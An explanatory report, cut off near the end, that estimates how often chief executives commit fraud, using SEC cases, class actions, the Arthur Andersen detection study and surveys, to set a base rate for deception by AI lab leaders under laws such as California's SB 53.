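# How often chief executives commit fraud, and what that says about the leaders of AI labs

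## The question and the terms it needs

Executive fraud is deception by the people who run a company, usually aimed at the investors, directors or officials who oversee them. Economists have tried to measure how common it is, and criminologists have tried to explain why people with so much to lose take the risk. Some people now worry that the head of a leading AI company could deceive its board and its regulators, or even use the technology to take political power. The record of past executives is one place to look for evidence. The question is how likely an AI lab's leader would be to commit serious deception or lawbreaking if we knew nothing about them except their job.

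Very few people hold the job. Sam Altman was still chief executive of OpenAI on 1 December 2026 (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026). Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Demis Hassabis gave up the title in August 2026 to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. For Google, "the lab's leader" could therefore mean any of these three people.

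Boards depend largely on what these leaders and other managers tell them, and regulators are not much better placed. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to send a state agency their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

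The safeguards behind that duty are weak. An analysis of the bill for the California Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The summaries of internal risk assessments are confidential, so the public sees less than the state does. The state cannot easily check what it receives, so a false report could go unnoticed for a long time. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

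### Base rates and how evidence changes them

Suppose 100 tenants have lived in a building over the years, and 20 of them fell behind on the rent. That 20% is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a defined group. The group, here the building's past tenants, is the reference class. If the landlord knows nothing about a new tenant and takes 20% as the chance that this person will fall behind, then 20% is the landlord's prior, the probability one starts from before weighing evidence about the particular person.

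The landlord could have picked another group. Tenants across the whole city might fall behind on rent less often than tenants in that building, and students might fall behind more often. The new tenant may belong to all three groups. There is no general rule for choosing the right one. This is an old problem in the philosophy of probability, and a serious one for estimating how likely AI lab leaders are to commit fraud.

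Now a letter arrives in which the tenant's previous landlord complains of late payment. The landlord goes back through the files. Of the 20 tenants who fell behind, 12 had come with a complaint like this one, or 60%. Of the 80 who paid on time, 8 had, or 10%. The complaint is therefore six times as common among late payers as among good ones, and that six is the likelihood ratio. To update the prior, one writes it as odds and multiplies:

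new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by six gives 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%. Counting past tenants gives the same answer, since 20 came with a complaint and 12 of those fell behind.

The starting odds matter as much as the letter, so something rare can remain unlikely even when the evidence looks damning. If only 1 tenant in 100 had ever fallen behind, the odds would start at 1 to 99, and an equally strong letter would raise them to 6 to 99, a probability of a little under 6%.

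The same arithmetic works for executives, except that nobody has a file of 100 past lab leaders, so the likelihood ratio is usually a judgement. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) notes that specialist American attorneys routinely file suits when a company's share price drops sharply, and then search its financial reports for misstatements. If honest chief executives attract such suits nearly as often as dishonest ones, the ratio is close to 1 and a suit should hardly change anyone's estimate. Proof that a chief executive forged a document has a much higher ratio, because honest ones almost never do that. A thorough outside audit that found nothing wrong would have a ratio below 1, which lowers the odds.

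It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Ten articles that repeat one former colleague's complaint should count as one complaint. If the reference class consists of fast-growing firms, the prior already accounts for a lab's fast growth, and multiplying by a further factor for growth would inflate the answer.

### What counts as fraud

Fraud is a material misrepresentation made knowingly. The legal definition is more exact and depends on who brings the case. The central American provision on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), forbids anyone, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, to make an untrue statement of a material fact or to omit a material fact whose absence makes their other statements misleading. A lab could break this rule without making a false statement if it told investors that its model had passed four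 safety tests but left out that it had failed a fifth.

Dyck and colleagues take three elements from established legal practice: misrepresentation, materiality and intent. Materiality separates fraud from the small untruths of business life. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor had promised Pennsylvania's transport department to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along for a fee. The paintwork met expectations, and the contractor made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the convictions for wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication), because the crime requires a material falsehood but not an intent to cause the victim financial loss. On the traditional test, a falsehood is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what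 to do, or if the speaker knew or should have known that the recipient would. The Court left open whether wire fraud calls for a stricter test, since the contractor had not contested the point.

Intent is harder to establish, and the law does not always require full knowledge. *18.2 Securities—Rule 10b-5 Claim*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allows for recklessness as well as knowledge. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, must prove intent under Rule 10b-5 but not under two related provisions of a 1933 statute, so an SEC case is not always an accusation of lying.

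A private investor who sues for damages must also prove reliance, meaning that they bought or sold because of the falsehood. The Ninth Circuit held in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Rana Research, Inc* (1993) that the SEC does not have to. A consultant had announced a "firm" takeover offer when there was none, and the target's shares, which had closed at $11.50, reopened at $15. The consultant argued that the SEC had to show that at least one investor had traded in reliance on the announcement. The judges disagreed because reliance bears on who may collect damages, and a person can break the rule even if no investor relied on the falsehood. Prosecutors are in a similar position, since the Seventh Circuit's *Definition of Material*, an instruction for criminal juries, requires only that the falsehood be capable of influencing the victim's decision. The government can therefore win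 a fraud case over a lie even when a shareholder cannot recover damages for it.

A lie to a regulator may not count as wire fraud, which must aim at money or property. In an example from the *Kousisis* opinion, tricking the government into handing over a gaming licence falls outside the offence. Other federal statutes punish false statements to the government, and SB 53 has its own ban. But Dyck and colleagues build their measures from investors' lawsuits, SEC accounting cases and restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published). A lab leader who lied only to a safety agency would probably not appear in such data unless investors later sued over the lie. This gap matters because deceiving a safety agency is one of the things people fear most from an AI lab.

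Being wrong is not in itself fraud. The drug-services company Omnicare told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later alleged that it had taken kickbacks. In the Omnicare case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if the belief turns out to be mistaken (Los Angeles Times, 2015). But the law firm Proskauer notes that, under another part of the ruling, an honest opinion can still mislead if listeners would assume a basis for it that the speaker does not have. A chief executive who sincerely believes a model is safe, but has not had anyone test it, could mislead in this way.

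Courts are also lenient towards vague corporate optimism, which lawyers call puffery. A federal appeals court applied that doctrine to Ford's statements about the quality of its products, according to Paul, Weiss, another law firm. A statutory safe harbour protects forecasts, but it does not cover everything phrased in the future tense. According to the Ninth Circuit's notes to its jury instruction, warning that a risk is merely possible when it has already come to pass is a false statement about the present. So a prediction that superhuman AI will arrive in three years is very unlikely to be fraud, even if it turns out to be wrong, but a warning that hackers "could" steal a model may well be fraud if they have already stolen it.

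Ordinary lawbreaking by a firm is a separate category, because a company can fix prices or pollute a river without lying to its investors. The statistics mix the two, because shareholders often sue companies for not disclosing such offences. When the Justice Department indicted the auction house Sotheby's for price fixing, shareholders sued the company for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from the scheme. In an earlier dataset that Dyck and colleagues draw on, 35% of the Rule 10b-5 violations were failures to disclose an underlying breach of the law.

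A chief executive can abuse power inside a firm without lying. Forcing out a critic or filling the board with friends might breach a duty to the company, or might break no law. Such conduct removes the people most likely to catch fraud, but a count of frauds will not include it.

### Reading a fraud rate

Most fraud figures count allegations. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they use "fraud" loosely, since every case in their data is an alleged fraud that ended in a settlement, with no court ruling on intent. They attribute this to directors' and officers' insurance, which does not pay for executives whom a court convicts and so gives everyone a reason to settle before a verdict. Firms and managers who face SEC accounting charges also typically neither admit nor deny guilt. Some of these people were surely innocent, but counting only proven frauds would miss nearly all fraud.

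There is also a gap between the frauds people commit and the frauds that others detect. Dyck and colleagues connect the two with a line of elementary probability:

share of firms committing fraud = share of firms that commit fraud and get caught ÷ detection likelihood

The detection likelihood is the share of all frauds that ever come to light. Dividing the share of firms caught committing fraud by this number gives the share that commit it. Suppose 2 firms in 100 are caught. If half of all frauds come to light, then 4 in 100 commit fraud. If only a quarter come to light, then 8 in 100 do. The share caught comes from public records, but nobody can observe the detection likelihood directly, so the result depends on an estimate of it.

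Datasets on fraud usually count firms, while the question about AI labs concerns individuals. The law also distinguishes a firm's fraud from an individual's. According to the Ninth Circuit's notes, a person "makes" a statement only by having ultimate authority over it. Heavy involvement in drafting is not enough, although someone who knowingly spreads another person's falsehood can also be liable. A firm can misstate its accounts because a divisional manager cheated without the chief executive's knowledge, and a chief executive can deceive the board for years while the published accounts remain accurate. The rate of fraud among firms could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among chief executives.

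In practice, the period a figure covers causes the most confusion. Dyck and colleagues count a company as committing fraud in every month of the period that investigators later identify, so one long fraud appears in several years' figures. They are measuring prevalence, the share of firms with a fraud under way in a given year, which differs from the chance that a firm starts a fraud at some point in a decade. Suppose that 2 firms out of 100 start a fraud every January and each fraud lasts exactly two years. In any year 4 firms have a fraud under way, so prevalence is 4%. Over ten years 20 firms start one, if none does so twice, so the chance for the decade is 20%. Multiplying the yearly prevalence by ten would give 40%, which is twice the right answer, and using 4% for the whole decade would give a fifth of it. Converting a yearly figure into a chance over a chief executive's career requires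 knowing how long frauds last and how often the same people commit them again.

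## Fraud cases brought against large public companies

Researchers who count corporate fraud in the United States mostly use SEC accounting cases, investors' lawsuits and restatements. None of these sources exists to measure fraud, and each misses different cases.

When the SEC acts over a company's accounts, it publishes an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release, or AAER, which summarises the alleged misconduct and often names the people involved. An AAER exists only if SEC staff learned of the problem and chose to pursue it. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, warn that the agency has limited resources, may favour cases it expects to win, and sometimes targets a single industry. One case can also produce several releases. Beasley and colleagues found 1,335 releases about 347 companies, so counting releases instead of companies would give a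 figure nearly four times too high.

A securities class action is a suit on behalf of all investors who traded while a company's statements were allegedly false. Private lawyers usually file after a sharp fall in the share price, so a lie that never moves the price is unlikely to lead to a suit. *Securities Class Action Filings*, a review of 2025 by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, found that 46% of the main type of federal suit filed from 1997 to 2025 had settled, 45% had been dismissed and only 22 cases had reached trial. In 2025, only 16% of these suits alleged accounting violations and 56% alleged false statements about the future.

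Restatements are the broadest measure, because a company has to correct a serious error in its accounts whether or not anyone lied. They can reveal problems that neither the SEC nor a private lawyer pursued. But a false claim about a product's safety may not affect the accounts, in which case it wouldn't lead to a restatement.

All three records mainly cover publicly traded companies, so a privately held AI lab could deceive its investors for years without appearing in any of them.

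### The share of companies accused each year

Dyck and colleagues studied large American companies between 1997 and 2005. Measures aimed at fraud flagged about 1 to 4% of the companies a year, while restatements flagged about 13%. Much of the difference is presumably due to restatements that corrected honest mistakes.

Newer figures for lawsuits fall in the same range. In 2025 investors sued 3.5% of the companies on the main American exchanges, close to the 2011–2024 average of 3.7%. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports that they sued 2.2% in the first half of 2026, an annual pace of 4.4%. These figures leave out suits that only challenge a merger, which would have raised the 2019 share from 5.4% to 8.9%.

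About half of the suits that have ended were settled. Counting only those lowers the long-run average from 3.7% to a little under 2% a year. Settlement is a crude filter, since companies sometimes settle weak claims to get rid of them and judges sometimes dismiss good ones. The average also counts companies in the year they were sued, whereas Dyck and colleagues count every year of the alleged fraud.

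### From companies to chief executives

Conclusions about individuals depend on how often a company's fraud involves its chief executive. The best evidence is two studies done for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and finance associations.

The first study found 294 alleged frauds in the AAERs of 1987 to 1997 and examined a random sample of 200 companies. Most were small, with median assets of $16 million. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases and the chief financial officer in 43%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *COSO's New Fraud Study* (1999), the researchers' own summary. In nearly half of the companies, the founder or original chief executive was still in charge. The summary gives no comparable figure for honest companies, so we can't conclude from this whether founders cheat more.

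For the second study, Beasley and colleagues had a team read all 1,759 AAERs issued from 1998 to 2007 and keep only cases in which the SEC alleged a breach of the main antifraud provisions. That left 347 companies, with median assets of just under $100 million. The SEC again named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%. The 72% is the right figure for a question about chief executives, because the often-quoted 89% includes cases that named only the finance chief.

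Suppose that 2% of large companies have a fraud under way in a given year that later comes to light, which is within the range Dyck and colleagues found. The frauds in the second COSO study lasted 31.4 months on average, or about 2.6 years, so about 0.76% of companies must start one each year to keep the share at 2%. Multiplying by 72%, the share of frauds in which the SEC named the chief executive, gives 0.55% of chief executives who each year become involved in a fraud for which the SEC later names them. Over ten years in the job, that comes to about 5.5%, if nobody does it twice. Starting from 1% or 4% instead of 2% gives about 3% or 11%.

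This is a rough estimate of accusations, and it could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the 72% comes mostly from small companies, where a chief executive can hardly avoid knowing about the accounts. The share may be lower at a company with tens of thousands of employees. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out every fraud that stayed hidden, and Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third are caught. An SEC accusation is also much weaker than proof of guilt. Within two years of the last release, prosecutors had indicted 21% of the chief executives, and 64% of those indicted, or about 13% of the total, were convicted.

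The second study also compared fraud companies with similar companies that had no known fraud, so it gives likelihood ratios of the kind the landlord needed. Among the fraud companies, 26% changed auditors between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of the others. A change of auditor was about 2.2 times as common among the fraud companies, which would raise a 2% prior probability of fraud to a little over 4%. Business dealings with insiders or their relatives were nearly useless as a warning, since 79% of the fraud companies and 71% of the others disclosed some.

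Auditors gave virtually all of the fraud companies an unqualified opinion, the standard clean verdict, on their last set of false accounts. After the stock exchanges tightened their rules on boards around 2000, board composition showed no statistically significant difference between the fraud companies and the companies they were compared with. A clean audit and a board of outsiders are therefore little evidence that a lab's chief executive is honest.

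### Errors in the databases

Most researchers download a ready-made database instead of reading 1,759 releases, and *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* explains how badly this can mislead them. Karpoff, Allison Koester, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined four databases that more than 150 papers had used: two of restatements, one of class actions and one of AAERs. They compared these databases with detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which the authorities had penalised a company for financial misrepresentation. The histories contained 12,905 events, about ten per case, including lawsuits, press releases and enforcement notices.

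Depending on the database, only 2.6% to 42.6% of the events involved fraud, based on the charges regulators brought. Each database also effectively omitted 13% to 61% of the events it was supposed to contain. Its first entry on a case came, on average, 109 to 1,008 days after the public first learned of the misconduct.

Entries that don't involve fraud inflate a base rate, while missing events lower it. Suppose a database flags 10 of every 100 companies. If 42.6% of its entries involve fraud, the fraud rate is about 4%, but if only 2.6% do, it is about 0.26%. Omissions have a smaller effect. If a database misses 61% of events, its count needs to be multiplied by about 2.6, whereas entries that don't involve fraud can inflate a count nearly fortyfold. An unfiltered database is therefore much more likely to overstate fraud than to understate it. The 13% figure for restatements is especially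 prone to this problem.

A case that enters the database nearly three years after it became public is counted in the wrong year, so a rise or fall in fraud may seem to follow a new law that had nothing to do with it. The choice of database also affects other findings. Karpoff and his co-authors reran tests of what happens to companies around the time their misconduct is exposed, swapping one database for another at random, and only 39% of the results held up.

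### Whether large companies offend more

Most public companies are small, so most frauds could occur at small companies even if large ones committed fraud more often. For example, if 100 of 5,000 companies committed fraud, and 25 of those were among the 500 large companies, most of the companies that committed fraud would be small, but the fraud rate would be 5% among large companies and 1.7% among the rest. The COSO studies may therefore give the misleading impression that fraud is a small-company problem.

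The sociologist Jennifer Schwartz and her colleagues compared more than 250 public companies linked to fraud in SEC filings from 2005 to 2013 with a control sample of companies that were not. *Big name corporations more likely to commit fraud* (Zaske, 2021) reports that Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, were nearly four times as common in the fraud group as in the control group. Companies on the New York Stock Exchange were nearly twice as common.

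A fourfold difference would raise a prior of 1% to almost 4%. This adjustment does not apply to the 1 to 4% that Dyck and colleagues found, because their figures already describe large companies.

It is hard to tell whether large companies cheat more or just get caught more, but there is some evidence that they attract more attention. In 2025 investors sued 5.8% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with 3.5% of all exchange-listed companies. Lawyers also seem willing to sue big companies over smaller drops in share price. Cornerstone Research looked at 27 recent suits in which the shares had fallen by less than 3% on a single disclosure. The median company was worth $6 billion before the drop, three times the median for all suits of the same type. Lawyers have an incentive to sue over small drops at big companies, because a 2% fall at a $100 billion company costs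 shareholders as much as a 20% fall at a $10 billion one.

Large companies may also have less to fear from punishment. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, examined public companies that federal prosecutors had pursued more than once between 2001 and 2018. These repeat offenders were much larger than companies with one offence and paid smaller fines relative to their size. But a larger company has more employees who might break the law, so repeated offences do not necessarily mean that its leaders are less honest.

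The fourfold figure probably reflects both more fraud at large companies and closer scrutiny of them, but none of this evidence separates the two. If scrutiny explains most of the figure, the records already include a larger share of large companies' frauds than of other companies'. Raising the estimated fraud rate for company size, and then again for hidden fraud using a detection rate typical of all companies, would make the estimate too high.

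### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

SEC enforcement has fallen sharply, while investors' lawsuits have risen again. The SEC counts are for fiscal years ending on 30 September, and the lawsuit counts are for calendar years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SEC enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| SEC actions against public companies and their subsidiaries | 80 | 56 | 16 |
| Securities class actions | 226 | 207 | 121 (first half) |
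| Class actions related to AI | 15 | 16 | 15 (first half) |

The SEC totals come from *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, partners at another law firm, say the 2025 total was already the lowest in at least 20 years. The counts for public companies come from an NYU Law database that starts in fiscal 2010.

Between about 5,100 and 5,300 companies had shares on the main exchanges in these years. The number of SEC actions fell from about 1.5% of the number of listed companies in 2024 to 0.3% in 2026. Only eight of the 2026 actions, half the total, concerned what companies had told investors. Misconduct by American executives is unlikely to have fallen that much in two years.

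A change of leadership at the SEC explains the timing better. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* reports that 93% of the fiscal 2025 actions against public companies came before the new leadership took over. Some decline is normal when leadership changes, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025), but 16 actions is less than half the previous low of 37. The new chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that the agency no longer judges its enforcement by the number of cases. In fiscal 2026, the agency brought no foreign-bribery cases against public companies for the first time in the database, after the White House had ordered the Justice Department to pause its own (Randall 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). These policies could lower the number of cases even if executives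 broke the law just as often.

Cases also lag behind the conduct they concern. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* notes that SEC investigations often take years and that most actions face a time limit of five years or longer. A fraud that began in 2026 might not appear in the statistics until the 2030s. The statistics also leave out inquiries that the SEC closes without action. It closed 1,095 such matters in fiscal 2025, more than twice the number of actions it filed, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). Some of those companies had surely done nothing wrong, but the total doesn't show how many.

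*Corporate Crime and Punishment* reports that the Justice Department filed 29% fewer corporate prosecutions in 2014 than in 2004, and that whistleblower tips to the SEC rose steadily from 2011 to 2018. Rewards for whistleblowers may have increased the number of tips without any increase in crime, according to the article. The government has no official rate of corporate crime, as it does for burglary, against which to check either trend.

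Lawsuit counts have their own distortions, as recent suits over AI show. Many accuse a company of "AI washing", which Insurance Journal (2025) describes as exaggerating or falsifying its AI capabilities. Of the 15 AI suits in the first half of 2026, seven concerned the development of AI and five concerned data centres. The AI suits made up 13% of the main type of suit but 73% of the market value that shareholders lost from the peak share price, and two of them accounted for $1.2 trillion. These losses reflect how highly investors had valued the companies and are weak evidence of whether anyone lied.

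Few of these cases are old enough to have an outcome. By the end of 2025, courts had dismissed 9 of the 21 AI suits that investors filed from 2021 to 2023, a slightly lower share than for other suits filed in those years. There are too few cases to conclude that accusations about AI are better founded than others.

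## Estimates of fraud that is never caught

To estimate how many frauds never reach the lawsuits and enforcement records, Dyck and colleagues wanted to compare companies under ordinary scrutiny with companies in which nearly every fraud came to light. For the second group, they chose the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

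In October 2001 Enron acknowledged an SEC inquiry, and an accounting scandal followed. Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies, was indicted in 2002 and collapsed, so all its clients had to find another auditor. A new auditor has good reason to expose old problems quickly, before it becomes responsible for them. Journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar fraud at Andersen's clients.

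The executives of those companies could not have foreseen this when they decided whether to cheat. The collapse therefore raised their chance of getting caught without changing how many frauds were already under way.

Dyck and colleagues took companies with more than $750 million in assets, of which 353 were former Andersen clients and 2,404 were not. They counted the frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Then they divided one group's rate by the other's:

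detection likelihood = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

Dividing the share of companies caught elsewhere by the share caught among Andersen's former clients gives the normal chance of detection if fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients. In that case, the share caught among the former clients is the true rate of fraud, and the share caught elsewhere is that rate multiplied by the normal chance of detection.

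Dyck and colleagues did this for four measures of misconduct. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios they report.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
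| SEC accounting cases (AAERs) | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The paper's best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about one fraud in three is caught. This estimate pools only the first two rows, because a new auditor is likely to notice false revenue but unlikely to discover that a client has been fixing prices. Pooling all four rows gives 0.38. The first row contains only 21 frauds, seven of them at Andersen's former clients, so the 168 restatements in the second row largely determine the best estimate.

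### From one in three to 10%

From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.39% of large companies a year had an alleged securities fraud under way that later led to a class action. Dividing by the detection likelihood gives the headline result:

3.39% ÷ 0.332 = 10.2%

Dividing by 0.45 and 0.24 instead gives roughly the 7 to 14% interval that Dyck and colleagues report. It reflects uncertainty about how likely fraud is to be detected, but not about whether the lawsuits were justified.

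The same division turns the 2.6% of companies with SEC accounting cases into 8%, and the 13.5% with restatements into 41%. Dyck and colleagues do not claim that 41% of large companies seriously misreport their accounts, since many of these misstatements may be inconsequential. Perhaps few are deliberate. In a study of misreporting, Celentano, Choi and Coyle found an intentional restatement in only about 1% of their observations. If a third of deliberate misstatements are detected, that would suggest a true rate of about 3%.

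The 10% figure also mixes two kinds of evidence, because the 3.39% comes from class actions and the one-third comes mostly from restatements. Dividing 3.39% by the class actions' own ratio of 0.47 gives 7.2%. Dyck and colleagues prefer one-third because Andersen's collapse probably left many non-accounting frauds undiscovered, which would make 0.47 too high. Their choice is reasonable, but it assumes that a price-fixing scheme is about as easy to hide as bad accounts, which the experiment can't test.

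An estimated 4% of large companies, not 10%, start a fraud each year, whether or not it is ever caught. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues found that 1.36% of large companies a year started a fraud that was eventually caught, while 3.4% had such a fraud under way. Dividing 1.36% by 0.332, the estimated share of frauds that are caught, gives about 4%.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The estimate of hidden fraud would be too high if Andersen was a lax auditor with unusually dishonest clients, because more of them would have been caught even without extra scrutiny. Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and the conviction was overturned on appeal. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies in 1998–2000, before the scandal. Class actions later alleged fraud in those years at 7.0% of Andersen's clients and 8.5% of the others. Restatements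 were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% against 13.7%, but the difference could be due to chance.

Records of exposed fraud can't show whether Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies, because a lax auditor would have kept its clients' frauds out of those records. Dyck and colleagues also used two statistical scores that flag suspicious patterns in a company's accounts, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on those either.

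They then repeated the experiment for frauds exposed in 2004–2006, when the extra attention should have faded. If Andersen's former clients had been caught more often because they were more dishonest, they should still have been caught more often in those years. The ratios for SEC cases and restatements were close to 1, at 0.98 and 1.12. The ratio for class actions was 0.63, meaning that fraud suits still hit former Andersen clients about 1.6 times as often as other companies. That could be chance, since there were only 53 suits, but it is a reason to trust the class-action row less than the restatement row.

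Andersen also had more utilities and fewer banks and computer companies among its clients than other auditors did. The restatement ratio stayed between 0.31 and 0.37 whichever industry was left out. But the ratio for frauds that auditors exposed rose from 0.29 to 0.59 without communications and transport companies, a change that is unsurprising with 21 cases.

The assumption that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud is surely false. In about a quarter of cases, according to research that Dyck and colleagues cite, the Andersen partner in charge moved to the new audit firm and kept the client. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection likelihood would be 0.27 instead of 0.33, and the share of companies committing fraud would be almost 13%. Auditors and the SEC probably also watched other companies more closely after Enron, which would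 have narrowed the gap between the groups and made normal detection look better than it was. Both errors make the estimate too low, which is why Dyck and colleagues call it a lower bound.

The 10.2% estimate is a lower bound only if the cases it counts are really frauds. To exclude weak cases, it leaves out lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Earlier legal research suggested that suits settling below about $1.5 to $2.5 million were generally frivolous. But a company with $750 million in assets might well pay $3 million to get rid of a weak claim. If one in five of the remaining suits had no merit, the estimate would fall to 8.2%, and if half had none, it would fall to 5.1%.

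The new auditors could have caused a similar error if, to distance themselves from Andersen, they insisted on restating accounts that contained only honest judgement calls. Those restatements would have raised the count among Andersen's former clients, lowered the ratio and made hidden fraud look more common than it was. Comparing the clients before Andersen's collapse cannot rule this out, because the new auditors had not yet arrived. The 10% is therefore better read as a central estimate, which could be too high or too low, than as a minimum.

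The age of the data adds more uncertainty. The period runs from the middle of one economic expansion to the middle of the next, so the 10% estimate is an average over a boom and a recession. Assuming that fraud was equally likely to be detected throughout, Dyck and colleagues estimated a rate of 14.6% in 2000–2001 and 7.0% at the end of the period. Congress tightened the rules on auditing and corporate governance in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, but the researchers could not tell whether the act reduced fraud.

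More recent evidence doesn't settle this. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* reports that banks' notices of suspicious activity and complaints to the federal consumer-finance regulator both rose over about a decade, but people may have become more willing to report. The SEC is also bringing far fewer cases against public companies in 2026, so the estimate that one in three frauds is caught could now be too high.

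### Earlier drafts

The estimate was higher before publication. Dyck and colleagues put it at 14.5% in a 2013 draft, and in 2014 they wrote that one large company in seven was committing fraud. By 2021 they had lowered the figure to 11%, and the published figure is 10%.

The 2014 calculation divided 4.0% by a detection likelihood of 0.267 to get 15%. That likelihood came from frauds that auditors exposed and left out the much larger set of restatements. Replacing it with the later figure of 0.332 lowers the estimate to 12%. The 4.0% included an allowance for frauds that had begun but had not come to light when the data ended. Without the allowance it was 3.4%, almost the same as the 3.39% in the published paper, which uses a newer set of lawsuits. Using 3.39% instead of 4.0% accounts for the rest of the fall to 10%. The estimate fell by a third although the experiment stayed the same, so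 the choice of data matters about as much as the statistical interval.

### Companies' own records

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School measured misconduct more directly, using confidential records of internal investigations that three large multinationals shared with him. He found more than two substantiated cases per company per week (Soltes 2019, *The frequency of corporate misconduct*).

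The three companies averaged about 96,000 employees. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* reports that their own files listed an average of 128 cases of misconduct per company in 2017: 18 of bribery, 16 of accounting fraud and 94 of other kinds, such as environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights. None of the companies appeared that year in the records of the Justice Department, the SEC or securities lawsuits. A public database of regulatory violations listed an average of two per company.

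Three companies are a small sample, so Soltes checked the result against figures from NAVEX, which runs whistleblower hotlines for thousands of companies. NAVEX's clients received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, or 1,344 a year for a company of 96,000. Of these reports, 18.5% concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators substantiated about half of all reports. Applying both rates gives about 124 cases a year, close to the original result of 128.

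These numbers cover much more than fraud by executives, so they do not mean that only one executive fraud in 64 becomes public. In the abstract of an earlier version, Soltes calls the cases financial misconduct, but only 34 of the 128 were bribery or accounting fraud, or about two every three weeks. Most of the people responsible must also have worked well below the top, since a company has one chief executive and these companies had 128 cases a year. The files also contain only what internal investigators found. A chief executive who deceives the board is in a better position than anyone else to keep investigators away, so the records probably miss the frauds most relevant to this report.

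### Surveys and models

Finance chiefs have a closer view of how accounts are prepared. In *Earnings Quality*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013) asked them what percentage of companies misrepresent their performance in a given year. The average answer was 18.4% among 169 finance executives at public companies and 30.4% among those at private companies. The question was about companies in general because few people would admit to distorting their own accounts. In *The Misrepresentation of Earnings*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2016) later reported the same survey's result as 20%.

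Dyck and colleagues cite the 18% in support of their own estimate, but the survey deliberately excluded fraud and asked only about misleading choices that the accounting rules allow. An executive might, for example, set aside too much money for bad debts in a good year and release it in a bad one to make profits look steady. The respondents thought that 40% of such distortions made profits look lower. Only about 5% of the executives invited to the survey responded, and those who did were partly guessing about other people's companies.

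Other economists have tried to infer hidden misconduct with a structural model. They write down how a chief executive would weigh the gains from a higher share price against the penalty for getting caught, and then look for the values that best reproduce the restatements that actually happened. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, did this for American companies from 2003 to 2010 (GAAP is the American accounting rulebook). The model implies that 60% of chief executives deliberately misstate earnings at least once. One who misstates revenue has a 2.95% chance of detection each year. Over five years, the chance of getting caught is:

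1 − (1 − 0.0295)^5 = 13.9%

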